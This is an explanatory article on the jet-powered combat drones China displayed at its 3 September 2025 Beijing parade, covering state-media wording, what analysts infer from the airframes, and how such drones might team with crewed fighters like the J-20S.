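# China's autonomous combat drones at the September 2025 Beijing military parade

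## What was shown in Beijing on 3 September 2025, and why?

On 3 September 2025, China held a military parade in central Beijing to mark 80 years since its victory over Japan in the Second World War. Japan signed its surrender on 2 September 1945, and China celebrates Victory Day the day after. The parade featured several new jet-powered combat drones alongside tanks, missiles and other aircraft. A combat drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or directly supports aircraft that do. State media said the new drones could fly with fighter jets, coordinate with one another and fight for control of the air. In April 2026, the New York Times reported that the display had caused alarm in Washington.

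Trucks carried the new drones through Tiananmen Square and none of them flew, so foreign analysts could see the airframes clearly but could not see how they fly.

Xi Jinping, who commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as head of the Central Military Commission, reviewed the troops. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un stood beside him. Sugiura (2025), in *中国人民解放軍の「戦略的威嚇」の展開*, counts leaders from 26 countries and calls the parade the third large one under Xi, after those in 2015 and 2019. The Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, also attended. He, Xi, Putin and Kim had never before appeared together in public, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flanked by Putin and Kim, Xi basks in military glory* (2025). More than 50,000 people watched from the square.

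The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Exovera's *China’s V-Day Commemoration Parade* (2025), counted more than 10,000 military personnel, over 100 aircraft and hundreds of ground armaments. Aita's *The Rapid Evolution of China’s Air Power* (2025) puts the equipment at about 100 types. The parade lasted about 70 minutes. Xinmin Evening News' *神剑翘首气如虹 英模执锐谱新传* (2025) gives the order as helicopters with flags, marching troops, ground equipment and then the other aircraft. The drones were in the ground section, in an "airborne unmanned" formation that followed one for uncrewed boats and submarines. The crewed jets flew over afterwards. Xinhua's list of the fighters that flew, printed in Guiyang Evening News (2025), includes the J-20S, the two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter. The J-20S is relevant here because its second crew member can direct drones.

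### The announcers' words, in Chinese and English

Xinhua's brief Chinese text on the drone formation, which Guiyang Evening News (2025) also carried, lists reconnaissance-and-strike drones, wingman drones and shipborne uncrewed helicopters "and other equipment", seven kinds in all. It gives their main tasks as battlefield reconnaissance, surveillance and strike. The count fits a broadcast still in The Aviationist's *China's New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025), which shows six combat drones lined up on their trucks; the helicopter would be the seventh. Two of the six were familiar types: the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing strike drone, and one that resembled the older Wing Loong.

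The most ambitious class is missing from that list. Its Chinese name appears in a report by two journalists at the state-controlled Global Times, Fan and Liu (2025), in *闻所未闻!多型开创性无人机亮相阅兵场*: 无人制空作战飞机, literally an uncrewed combat aircraft for control of the air. State television's English channel had it as well, in CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025). Xinhua's English report, in China Daily's *March-past of China's V-Day parade begins with flag-guarding echelon* (2025), left it out just as the Chinese one did. The different versions line up like this:

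| Chinese | Literal sense | CGTN | Xinhua's English, in China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 察打一体无人机 | drone that both scouts and strikes | reconnaissance-and-strike drones | reconnaissance-and-strike drones |
| 无人僚机 | uncrewed wingman | unmanned wing planes | wingman drones |
| 无人制空作战飞机 | uncrewed combat aircraft for control of the air | unmanned air-domination planes | (absent) |
| 舰载无人直升机 | shipborne uncrewed helicopter | unmanned aircraft carrier-borne helicopters | unmanned ship-based helicopters |
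| 隐蔽出击 | go out to attack under concealment | attack in a way that is difficult to be detected | stealth assault |
| 广域覆盖 | cover a wide area | covering a wide range of space | cover wide range |
| 自主协同 | coordinate autonomously | automatically coordinate with one another | collaborate autonomously |

By the evening, CGTN's *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025) was using "air-dominance" instead of "air-domination". Defensemirror.com's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China’s V-Day Parade* (2025) used the ordinary English military term, "air superiority". An air-superiority drone's job is to fight other aircraft.

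Two of the differences in the table affect the meaning. "Carrier-borne" is too narrow because the Chinese word covers any ship. Fu Qianshao, a military commentator whom Fan and Liu interviewed, said frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships could carry the helicopter too. The other difference is in the last row, which foreign readers picked up. The Chinese phrase does not include "with one another", so it leaves open whether the drones coordinate among themselves, with a crewed fighter, or both. The word for "autonomously", *zizhu*, also has a broad meaning. Xinhua used it again in the next sentence to say that China had developed the drones on its own.

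### Remote control, wingmen and drones that fight alone

The oldest way to use a combat drone is to pilot it remotely. Someone on the ground steers it over a data link, a radio connection that carries orders up and sensor data back, and a person decides when to fire. Zhang Xuefeng, another commentator in Fan and Liu's report, said most of the attack drones China had shown before worked this way and mainly struck ground targets. He doubted that the method could work in air combat, where the situation changes too fast for an operator far to the rear to keep up.

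A wingman drone, or loyal wingman, flies its missions with a crewed fighter, an arrangement called crewed-uncrewed teaming. Zhang described the drone as a set of sensors and weapons outside the fighter. It can also scout a target, jam enemy electronics, or pose as the crewed aircraft to draw attention away from it. The pilot becomes something like the commander of a small formation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* quotes the state-run China Daily, which gave the second crew member of the J-20S the job of "guiding unmanned aircraft to hit enemy targets". The US Air Force calls its wingman drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, and analysts often use that name for the Chinese ones too.

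An independent combat drone would fight without a crewed aircraft leading it. Zhang put the air-superiority drones in this class and claimed that their stealth, agility and high autonomy were all evident from the outside. Stealth may be, since it depends heavily on shape, but autonomy is software, which observers can't see by looking at the airframe. Zhang's explanation relied instead on the drones' role. He argued that a drone meant to fight other aircraft must be able to act on its own, so these "may" have more advanced electronics and AI. That is a reasonable guess about what the designers would need, but it doesn't establish what they have built.

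It is unclear whether two large tailless drones at the parade are air-superiority drones or loyal wingmen. Analysts call them Type A and Type B because their official names are unknown. The parade's announcers gave them the air-superiority role, but Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, reports that the announcers also presented them, along with two smaller drones, as loyal wingmen. Fan and Liu treat these as separate classes. The PLA may want the large drones to do both jobs, or it may not have decided yet.

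The word "autonomy" is easier to misunderstand than any of these labels. It means the ability to carry out a task without human input during it, and a drone can have it for one task but not the next. Suppose two drones on patrol take off, hold formation and steer around a storm with nobody at the controls. One of them detects an aircraft, and they split up so that one can track it while the other moves into a better position. They have flown and coordinated without human input so far, but an observer on the ground might not be able to tell whether a person or software then chooses the target. If a person in a nearby fighter studies the track and orders the shot, a human chose the target. If the drone's own software classes the aircraft as hostile and fires, the drone has acted as an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

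Xinhua claimed only coordination for the flying drones. For the uncrewed boats and submarines in the formation just ahead of them, it went further and claimed autonomous detection and identification, which CGTN translated as "independent target identification". This difference is weak evidence of what these systems can do, because the claims are parade slogans of four or six characters each, not technical specifications. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some state media reports said the more advanced drones could strike targets without human guidance.

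### What the display was for

Chinese officials explained the parade several times, and the emphasis varied with the audience. Major General Wu Zeke, a deputy director of the office that organised it, briefed the press in Beijing on 20 August. According to Chinascope's summary, *PLA Briefs on Parade Preparations, Emphasizes Loyalty to Xi Jinping*, he gave the parade four meanings and put the army's loyalty first. In China Daily's (2025) version, he added that the weapons would demonstrate an ability "to win future wars" and to uphold world peace.

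Eight days later a questioner asked Assistant Foreign Minister Hong Lei what China wanted to tell the rest of the world. According to Global Times' *FM responds to what message China hopes to convey* (2025), Hong began with peaceful development, then said China would never seek hegemony and "never engage in an arms race". The defence ministry used tougher language after the parade. Kadidal quotes its spokesperson as saying on 10 September, "Only by being able to fight can we stop war." The spokesperson added that China keeps to a defensive policy.

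The meaning of "defensive" depends on what Beijing counts as its own. At the *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense* (2025), held on 28 August, the Chinese ministry's spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said the country develops weapons to safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests. He also called Taiwan an internal affair of China and, when asked about the island's defence budget, promised that the PLA would keep improving its "ability to fight and win". A war over Taiwan, the one in which American pilots would be most likely to meet these drones, would therefore count as defensive in the ministry's usage.

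Analysts outside China also mostly treat the parade as a message, but differ over whom it was for. J. Michael Dahm, who studies the Chinese military at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the PLA was showing the world "exactly what they want us to see". In his view, the parade was meant to show Chinese citizens that the Communist Party is strong, controls the military and is keeping its promise to build a powerful country. It was also meant to show neighbours that China can protect its territory and interests, and to show the United States and its allies that the PLA is developing the means to challenge them. Dahm also thought the guests' presence supported the claim that China is ready to lead an alternative to the American-led order.

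Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ranked the audiences differently. According to a George Washington University site, he told defence reporters that Beijing saw the parade as part of a patriotic push at home, and that the second audience was the "Global South" and nearly every country except the United States and Taiwan. Exner's *Parsing China's Military Parade* is closer to Dahm's view and lists intimidating possible adversaries among the goals. CSIS's *China's Military Display and Its Indo-Pacific Message* interpreted the parade and a three-way handshake between the leaders of China, India and Russia as a rebuke to American economic and security policy in the region.

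All of these are inferences from the guest list, the choice of equipment and the staging, not from Chinese planning papers. The inferences about the domestic audience are well supported, since Wu himself put loyalty first on his list. Heath's ranking is also plausible for the parade as a whole, because leaders from Asia and Africa were guests in the stand and the Americans were not. It seems less plausible for the drones, which most spectators would have seen only as strange-looking aircraft on trucks. Air forces that might have to fight these drones have a practical reason to study details such as the position of an air intake, and the PLA surely knew that their staff would go through the footage frame by frame.

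American reactions that week were mixed. General Kevin Schneider, who commands the US Air Force in the Pacific, said he and his colleagues had discussed the coming parade and agreed that its "big focus is on messaging". "We are not deterred," he told the Mitchell Institute, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. President Donald Trump called the occasion "very, very impressive", in Exner's account, but as the parade began he also posted a message to Xi, sending regards to Putin and Kim "as you conspire against the United States of America". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China's ties with other countries target no third party, as L'Orient Today's *China says it does not target any third party* reported.

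### What China held back

The PLA kept two of its newest aircraft, both prototypes that had recently become publicly known, out of the parade. One was the J-36, a large crewed fighter-bomber whose two pilots sit side by side. The other was a smaller design with lambda-shaped wings, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the J-XX and says may be a drone. Both belong to the generation after the J-20. Dahm pointed out that China does not usually fly experimental aircraft at national parades, so their absence is weak evidence of how their development is going.

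Some drones were also absent from the parade. Dahm counts five Chinese CCA designs, Types A to E, and Type C did not appear. Kadidal writes that another drone, the GJ-X, was brought to Beijing for the parade but did not take part. Aita had predicted that the trucks would carry the FH-97A, a wingman drone previously seen at Chinese air shows, but found that they carried a redesigned aircraft instead.

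The organisers gave the public class names for the drones that did pass through the square and a few slogans about the drones' abilities. Peng (2025) wrote in *China's New Sword*, a series by the state broadcaster CGTN meant to explain the new weapons to foreigners, that the parade had shown them "with almost no details provided". CGTN had to base its explanations on information that was already public.

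## Which drones were they, and what do their shapes reveal?

Officials released so few details that most of what outsiders know about the drones comes from photographs and video of them on their trucks. Analysts have sorted the older types from the new ones, estimated sizes from the trucks and satellite images, and compared visible features with those of aircraft they already understand. These methods work well for some questions, such as whether a drone has a tail that would reflect radar, but poorly for others, such as how far it can fly.

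### The naval flying wing, the armed scout and the helicopter

The flying wing at the front of the line-up was the GJ-21, the navy's version of the GJ-11. (GJ stands for *gongji*, "attack".) Early reports, including one The Aviationist published that evening, called it the GJ-11, which has the same basic shape. Andreas Rupprecht, a researcher on Chinese military aviation, spotted two GJ-21s, numbered 21 and 22, in pictures taken around the time of the parade. According to The Aviationist (2025), he also found a rehearsal photograph in which the navy markings were much clearer, and wondered whether someone had repainted the drone just before the parade. That could explain why many viewers missed the markings.

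The numbers 21 and 22 look like those of individual aircraft, so they don't prove that the drone is the GJ-21. But Kadidal and Plunkett report in *China's Type 076 Sichuan takes on GJ-21 UCAV mock-up* that Chinese state media use "GJ-21" for the naval drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes the parade version as a new model with folding wings, for use from ships. Together, the markings and wings make it almost certain that the PLA showed the naval drone.

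The original GJ-11 has no tail. It has an air intake on top, a flattened rear end and a weapons bay in its belly, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems puts its load at two tons. In a television report described in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), commentator Zhang Xuefeng estimated that the drone weighs over 10 tons at take-off and has a wingspan at least as wide as that of some light fighters.

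The GJ-21 adds equipment for operating from a ship. Its wings fold to save deck space. A bar on the nose wheel lets a catapult pull it forward for take-off, and a hook under the tail catches a cable to stop it on landing. Eight months after the parade, The Aviationist (2026) still had no picture of the GJ-21's weapons bays, so its weapons load is only assumed to match the GJ-11's.

The armed drone that resembled a Wing Loong belongs to an older, slower class that circles for long periods, looks for ground targets and strikes them. Its exact model is uncertain. China has since revealed the GJ-3A, an enlarged relative of the Wing Loong that probably weighs more than 6 tons at take-off. Liang (2026), in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*, called the GJ-3A's August 2026 showing its first in public. If that is literally true, the parade drone was not a GJ-3A.

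The helicopter was new to foreign observers. In *Glimpses Of China’s New Air Combat Drones Emerge Ahead Of Massive Military Parade*, the American defence news site TWZ suggested from rehearsal pictures that it might have intermeshing rotors. In that layout, two side-by-side rotors tilt outwards, and the blades of one pass between those of the other. Because the rotors turn in opposite directions, the helicopter needs no tail rotor and takes up less room on a ship. The American K-MAX cargo helicopter has the same layout.

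The shipborne uncrewed helicopter that announcers presented at the parade may be the Wuzhi-2, which the navy exhibited at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. China Youth Daily's *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026) calls the Wuzhi-2 China's first shipborne uncrewed helicopter and lists its tasks as scouting, pointing out targets, correcting gunfire, relaying communications and helping to find submarines. None of these tasks requires it to carry its own weapons, although Inside Unmanned Systems had earlier credited the parade helicopter with attack missions too.

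### The two large tailless drones

Type B attracted the most attention. Its wings are roughly diamond-shaped, with a front edge that slopes back, a rear edge that slopes forward, and cut-off tips. A sharp ridge runs along each side of the nose to an air intake on the side of the body. Its single engine exhausts through a round nozzle at the back. Kadidal, who writes for the defence publisher Janes, estimates that it is about 18 m long with a wingspan of 11.7 m. That is about the size of the J-10, a crewed, single-engine Chinese fighter. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) also compares its size to the J-10's.

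Type A is shorter but wider, with a span of almost 13 m by Kadidal's estimate. The rear edge of its wing has a kink, so each side looks a little like the Greek letter lambda. It also has a single engine and side intakes, but its nose is much slimmer and has no sensor housing underneath.

The makers of both drones are unconfirmed. TWZ noted that the broader one, which matches Type B, closely resembled an airframe or mock-up in a January 2025 satellite image of the main plant of Shenyang, an aircraft maker. The Aviationist compared Type B's intakes to those of the J-20 and Type A's to those of the J-35, China's other stealth fighter, and suggested that reusing established designs and suppliers had sped up development. Similar intakes are weak evidence for that, because engineers solving the same problem often arrive at similar shapes.

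### The two small wingman drones

The other two new drones are smaller. Each has two tail fins that lean outwards in a V and one air intake on top of the body. One has ordinary swept wings and a thick body, with an intake far forward and a housing that runs almost the whole length of the aircraft. The other has diamond-shaped wings and a longer, sharper nose. Its intake is nearer the middle and its exhaust is a narrow slit.

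Aita identified the swept-wing drone as a redesigned member of the FH-97 family, made by the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The first FH-97, shown in 2021, looked very much like the XQ-58A Valkyrie from the American company Kratos. Aita thought the parade drone kept the family's outline but, with its single top intake, closely resembled the YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's CCAs. TWZ also saw a resemblance to the FH-97, but found that the drone's fins were shaped differently from the YFQ-42A's. The Aviationist compared the drone to the FH-97 before the parade but, after a clearer view, found that it looked significantly different from the FH-97 renderings and models, which had also differed from one another.

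The number of engines is evidence against the family link. Newdick (2026) reports in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* that a full-size FH-97A with two engine nozzles appeared at the Zhuhai show in late 2026, and that earlier versions also had two engines. Kadidal describes both small parade drones as single-engine aircraft. If he is right, the swept-wing drone is probably a different aircraft with a similar outline, though Newdick considers the question open.

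One of the two small drones is now officially called the GJ-12. 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster, announced the name in December 2026 in *倒计时3天！这些神秘装备即将揭晓* (2026). China Youth Daily reports that the drone was introduced at the parade with only the four characters for "uncrewed wingman". The newspaper lists its main tasks as suppressing air defences, helping to win control of the air and supporting troops on the ground. It can carry guided weapons to attack aircraft and surface targets.

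The broadcaster admired one drone's cleverly hidden engine nozzle. In Liang's *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (2026), military commentator Zhang Junshe described the smooth, pointed nose of what seems to be the same aircraft. Neither account specifies which of the two drones it is. The diamond-winged one is a reasonable guess because both details fit it slightly better, but the swept-wing one also has a V-shaped tail, a top intake and a small exhaust.

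Even the serial numbers have caused confusion. Kadidal gives 53431 to the diamond-winged drone. The Aviationist gives it to the swept-wing one and has the diamond-winged drone travelling beside it as 53432. One of them must be mistaken, so wing shape is the safer way to match a description to a photograph. (What the numbers might reveal about military service is a separate matter.)

The letters analysts use after A and B are no more reliable. Inside Unmanned Systems calls the two small drones C and D. Dahm counts Type C as missing from the parade, which would make them D and E.

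| | Type A | Type B | Swept-wing wingman | Diamond-winged wingman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' letter | A | B | C or D; D or E in Dahm's count | C or D; D or E in Dahm's count |
| Janes's number | CCA 3 | CCA 4 | CCA 1 | CCA 2 |
| Announced role | air superiority; also wingman, according to Kadidal | air superiority; also wingman, according to Kadidal | wingman | wingman |
| Wing | lambda | diamond with cut-off tips | swept | diamond |
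| Tail | none | none | two fins in a V | two fins in a V |
| Air intake | one on each side, with a plate between intake and body | one on each side, leaning forward, with a bump instead of a plate | one on top, far forward | one on top, near the middle |
| Estimated size | span almost 13 m; shorter than Type B | about 18 m long, span 11.7 m | smaller than Types A and B | smaller than Types A and B |
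| Closest foreign design | no close match | Turkey's Kizilelma in role, but not in shape | XQ-58A; Aita prefers the YFQ-42A | no close match |

### Why leave off the tail?

An aircraft's upright fin works like the feathers on an arrow. If the nose swings to one side, air pushes on the fin and straightens the aircraft out. The fin is also a large flat surface that can reflect radar waves back to their source, especially when they come from the side. Removing the fin makes the aircraft stealthier and lighter, but the aircraft then tends to swing sideways. Its flight computer has to make constant small corrections, usually by increasing the drag on one wing.

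Kadidal reports that the entire wingtip moves on both Type A and Type B, which would give the computer one way to do this. Designers would hardly accept such a complication unless they wanted the drones to be hard to detect by radar. The drones' shapes alone don't show how hard they are to detect, because that also depends on materials, coatings and how well the panels fit.

The V-shaped tails of the smaller drones are a compromise between stealth and ease of control. Zhang Junshe told Liang that two slanted fins replace the separate vertical and horizontal ones. This leaves fewer surfaces to reflect radar, and the aircraft is easier to control than one with no tail.

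He also listed three advantages of an intake on top: the body hides it from radar on the ground, it leaves room inside for weapons or equipment, and it is less likely to suck in runway debris. However, the body can block the airflow when the nose points steeply upwards, as it often does in a dogfight. A top intake therefore suits a drone that approaches quietly and fires from a distance better than one that turns hard. A Chinese commentary on ifeng.com, *中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海* (2026), credits the GJ-12 with better manoeuvrability than a flying wing, which is consistent with a top intake because flying wings are not especially agile either.

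### Are Types A and B supersonic?

The case for supersonic speed begins with the intakes. A jet engine needs air to arrive smoothly and below the speed of sound, even when the aircraft is flying faster than sound, so the intake has to slow the air down. It also has to keep out the thin layer of slow, turbulent air that clings to the aircraft's skin.

Many older fighters do this by setting the intake slightly away from the body, with a plate in between. Type A has such plates. Type B instead has a smooth bump in front of each intake that pushes the sluggish air aside, a design called a diverterless supersonic intake. It weighs less than the older arrangement and removes a gap that would reflect radar.

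The bump is weaker evidence of speed than its name suggests, because The Aviationist also saw signs of one on the small diamond-winged drone, which otherwise looks like a slower design. TWZ put more weight on the whole arrangement, including its forward-leaning side intakes, which resemble those of new crewed fighters.

Type B's round nozzle adds to the case, because it appears to be adjustable and TWZ presumes that it belongs to an engine with an afterburner. An afterburner burns extra fuel in the hot exhaust for more thrust, usually for take-off, rapid acceleration or supersonic flight. The exhaust then needs a wider opening, which an adjustable nozzle provides. A round nozzle is easier to detect from behind, by radar and by heat, than the hidden exhausts of the smaller drones. Type B's has zigzag edges, which reduce the reflection at some radar frequencies but don't remove it. The designers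 seem to have given up some stealth for more thrust.

TWZ notes that the nozzle might instead belong to an early version, and that a flatter, stealthier one could replace it. Russia's S-70 Okhotnik drone went through a similar change, and the GJ-11 also became stealthier in a redesign. Engineers may use whatever fighter engine is available to get a prototype into the air. TWZ still judges Type B "very likely supersonic capable", which seems right given the combination of intakes, nozzle and slender body, though none of these would be enough alone. Photographs can't show the drone's top speed.

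### What the sensor and weapons bays suggest

Type B has a faceted housing under its nose that resembles the one on the American F-35. The F-35's housing contains an infrared camera system, which detects heat. A similar system would let the drone look for other aircraft without using radar, whose transmissions can reveal the drone's position. The J-20 and J-35 have similar housings, and TWZ took this as a further sign that Type B is for fighter missions.

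A heat sensor can also find targets on the ground, though. The Aviationist listed both uses for the housing, which looks the same from the outside either way. The sensor therefore supports the idea that Type B can find its own targets, but it is poor evidence of what kind of targets they are.

Kadidal noticed sensors on the outer sides of Type B's intakes that appear to warn of lasers pointed at the aircraft, and another small infrared or laser port on the upper left of its nose. Type A has no visible sensor under its nose. It might rely on other aircraft to find targets, or its designers might not have fitted a sensor yet.

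Missiles hung under the wings reflect radar, so a stealthy aircraft has to carry them inside. Long seams from bay doors are therefore good evidence that a drone carries weapons, or at least has room for them, but they are easy to misread because wheel doors and maintenance hatches also leave seams.

Kadidal thought that all four new drones had an internal weapons bay, and TWZ saw space for large bays under Type B. Kadidal also saw what looked like more bays on Type A's sides, but wasn't sure they were for weapons. But The Aviationist saw no side doors on either tailless drone or on the diamond-winged wingman, only possible ones on the swept-wing wingman. A bay under Type B is well supported, and the other three drones probably have one each, but nobody can tell from the closed doors which missiles or bombs would fit inside.

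The Aviationist suggested, based on the swept-wing drone's thick body, that it could be a "missile truck", which would carry many weapons and fire them at targets that other aircraft had found. The body's size supports this idea, but the space could also hold fuel, radios or jamming equipment.

### Does Type A belong on an aircraft carrier?

Kadidal reports that Type A's wings appear to fold, and Inside Unmanned Systems points to a groove in the wing that could mark folding tips. Both take this as a hint that the drone might be meant to operate from ships.

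Type A's apparent folding wings are only weak evidence that it was designed for carriers. The GJ-21 has folding wings too, but it also has a tail hook and a catapult bar. Kadidal could find no hook on Type A, and its landing gear lacked the twin wheels and extra strength needed to survive carrier landings. Folding wings would also save space in a shelter on land, and the groove near the end of Type A's wing might just be the joint of a moving wingtip.

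A naval version could follow, as the GJ-21 followed the GJ-11. The aircraft on the truck didn't look ready to land on a ship.

### Fighter or expensive wingman?

The size of the two large drones is one of the better clues to what the PLA wants from them. Air forces mostly want wingman drones to be cheap enough to buy in numbers and to risk losing. TWZ argues that this requires accepting a lighter load, a shorter range, less stealth and, above all, lower performance. A drone as big as a J-10, with a fighter's intakes and what looks like a fighter's engine, does not fit that description, so TWZ considers Type B more an uncrewed fighter than a wingman, though it could still cooperate with crewed aircraft.

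Turkey's Kizilelma is one of the few other drones with a similar purpose. It has one engine, and its makers say later versions will fly faster than sound. Its small forward wings and upright fins make it less stealthy than either Chinese design.

Type B's size is persuasive evidence that it was designed to fly like a fighter, but much weaker evidence that its main job is to fight other aircraft. A fast, stealthy drone with a large weapons bay could also bomb an air-defence site, and TWZ itself lists strike and reconnaissance among Type B's possible missions. The most direct evidence for the air-combat role is still the name that the announcers used.

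The relationship between the two large drones is also unclear. TWZ suggests they could be rival designs for one requirement, with the PLA planning to choose between them. They could equally have different roles, which would explain why only one has a sensor under the nose.

### What photographs can't show

An aircraft's range depends on its weight, how much fuel it carries and how quickly its engine burns that fuel. TWZ expects Type B to fly a long way for such a fast aircraft because it has a sleek shape and no cockpit, seat or oxygen supply to carry. These are good reasons to expect a longer range, but they aren't enough to calculate it in kilometres.

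The engine is nearly as uncertain. Hurin, a pseudonymous observer of the Chinese military whom The Aviationist quotes, thought the large tailless drones might use the WS-10 or the WS-15 and have a maximum take-off weight above 15 tons. Both are Chinese fighter engines, but the WS-15 is considerably more powerful, so the drones' speed, load and range could differ a lot depending on which one they use.

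Type B's broader nose could hold a larger radar antenna than Type A's, and a larger antenna can generally detect targets further away. But photographs cannot show whether either drone has a radar, because it would sit behind the nose cone. In Liang's article, Fu Qianshao said that another new drone, at the Zhuhai show, seemed to have room for a radar in its nose, but that it was unclear whether it carried one.

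The software is the most important thing missing from the pictures, so they can't show how autonomous the drones are, as Inside Unmanned Systems also points out.

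## How is a drone meant to fight beside a crewed fighter?

Chinese officers and designers say they want drones in crewed-uncrewed teams to go where the danger is greatest while the people stay further back. Aita, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, writes that China wants to send drones into high-risk airspace while crews in aircraft far behind control them.

Aita's *Future Air Battles Envisioned by China* cites a 2023 article in the PLA's official newspaper in which Jiang Yan and Liu Zhengyuan proposed that drones find targets and crewed aircraft shoot at them from farther back. In July 2022, state television had already shown a navy fighter unit trying something similar in an exercise. The fighters fired air-to-air missiles while drones far ahead tried to send them targeting data. Aita does not say whether the attempt worked.

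Losing a drone also costs less than losing a stealth jet, as the aviation commentator Wu Peixin told Zhao (2025) in *Guardians of the skies*. But according to the ifeng.com commentary on the drones at the 2026 Zhuhai air show, their ability to fight alone will probably remain limited for a long time, so they will mostly need to work with crewed jets.

### From the briefing to the landing

Chinese descriptions leave out many practical details. American ones fill some of the gaps, though the PLA may do some of the steps differently.

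Before takeoff, planners choose the targets and decide whether each drone will carry missiles, sensors or jamming equipment. A drone that takes off with only a jammer can't fire missiles later. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study of American CCAs, also recommends preparing sets of instructions in advance, so that the pilot could assign a whole task quickly instead of working out the details during a fight.

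Planners also have to decide who gives the drones orders. CSIS favours the pilot for attacks on enemy fighters, because the situation changes quickly. It favours a command centre for most attacks on supply lines, which require coordination over a large area.

The drones then take off and meet the fighter. The Defense Post reports that in a film for the Chinese air force's anniversary in November 2025, a controller tells a J-20 pilot that a GJ-11 has reached its position. The pilot confirms and sets up a link with the drone.

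After joining up, some of the drones move ahead and search. They can use radar, look for heat or listen for the enemy's radar signals. When a drone detects an aircraft, it sends the aircraft's position, course and speed over the data link, and the fighter's computer combines them with data from other sensors. Two sensors tracking one aircraft from different angles can make it look like two, so the computer has to combine the data carefully. Chinese officials say the J-20S also has high-bandwidth connections to China's BeiDou satellites and to radars on the ground, according to Aita.

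Someone then divides up the targets. In one CSIS example, the leader of a flight of two F-35s, each with four drones, learns that more enemy aircraft are coming than she expected. She orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy aircraft while the crewed jets pull back to regroup. In another, commanders on the ground take the drones away from a group of F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The F-35s continue their mission, but at greater risk.

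The drone can fire its own missile or send targeting data so that the fighter can fire. Either arrangement leaves open who approves the shot. A rough target position from the drone is enough for a warning, but a missile needs a precise and recent one, and often corrections in flight until its own sensor finds the target.

Afterwards, a surviving drone can check the damage and fly home. If the enemy shoots a drone down, no pilot dies, but the formation loses whatever the drone was carrying, and the crew has to reassign its job.

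### The drone's possible jobs

The FH-97A is a well-publicised example of the Chinese concept, though it was absent from the parade. Its chief designer, Deng Shuai, explained the concept in an interview at the 2022 Zhuhai air show, which Defense Mirror reported in *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone*.

The FH-97A would act as a forward sensor. It would fly ahead of the formation, make contact first and send back targeting data so that the fighter could fire before the enemy did. The drone would need good sensors, enough stealth to get close and a data link that works almost continuously.

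Aita also lists decoy missions among the drone's potential uses. A decoy has to look like a fighter on radar, so a small stealthy drone would need reflectors or transmitters to appear larger. It also has to fly roughly as a fighter would. Its sensors can be poor, and it should be cheap because it is meant to attract missiles.

Deng proposed sending the drone close to enemy air defences to jam them while the fighter gets through. A jammer near a radar needs less power than a distant one, but the drone still has to generate enough electricity and get rid of the heat. Its transmissions also reveal its position, and some missiles can home in on them.

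According to Deng, the FH-97A would also carry eight small air-to-air missiles in its weapons bay. A missile carrier can have modest sensors if other aircraft find the targets. But the missiles, and the fuel needed to carry them, make the drone bigger and more expensive to lose.

Attacking air defences may be the hardest job, because radars and launchers can move or switch off, and the drone has to survive within range of their missiles. Aita describes a Chinese concept in which the FH-97 carries several small FH-901 loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The drone could release them from a distance.

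No single aircraft would be ideal for all of this. Deng proposed interchangeable equipment, including pods for jamming, reconnaissance, fuel or extra missiles. External pods would make the drone less stealthy, though.

Deng was describing a display model. Newdick reports that a redesigned FH-97A is now in flight testing, so the number of missiles and other details may have changed.

### How much warning does a drone give?

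A simple calculation shows the benefit of a forward sensor. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular Chinese aircraft. Suppose a crewed fighter and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other at 900 km/h. Each covers 0.25 km per second, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.5 km per second. If the crewed fighter's radar can detect the enemy at 100 km, its pilot has 200 seconds before the two aircraft meet.

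If a drone with an equally good radar flies 150 km ahead of the crewed fighter, it detects the enemy 250 km from the fighter. That leaves 500 seconds, which is 300 seconds (five minutes) more than the fighter would have alone.

The difference is larger in practice, because the enemy doesn't need to reach the fighter to attack it. If the enemy can fire a missile from 80 km away, a pilot without a drone has only 40 seconds between detecting the enemy and coming within its range. With the drone, the pilot has 5 minutes and 40 seconds, which is enough time to turn away, climb, call for help or get into position to fire first.

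The drone gives less extra warning if its radar is weaker or if both sides fly faster. With a radar that detects the enemy at 60 km, it adds 3 minutes and 40 seconds instead of five minutes. With the original radar but both sides flying at 1,800 km/h, it adds two and a half minutes.

The drone itself gets no such benefit. It comes within the enemy's missile range 40 seconds after detecting the enemy, just as the fighter would have without the drone. If the enemy can detect the drone too, the air force that sent it has to be willing to lose it.

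### The second crew member in the J-20S

The state-owned company AVIC makes the J-20S, and its designers say the aircraft can coordinate with drones in combat, according to Zhao. Kadidal reports in *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft* that AVIC also gives it a role in tactical command and control, meaning its crew could direct other aircraft during a fight.

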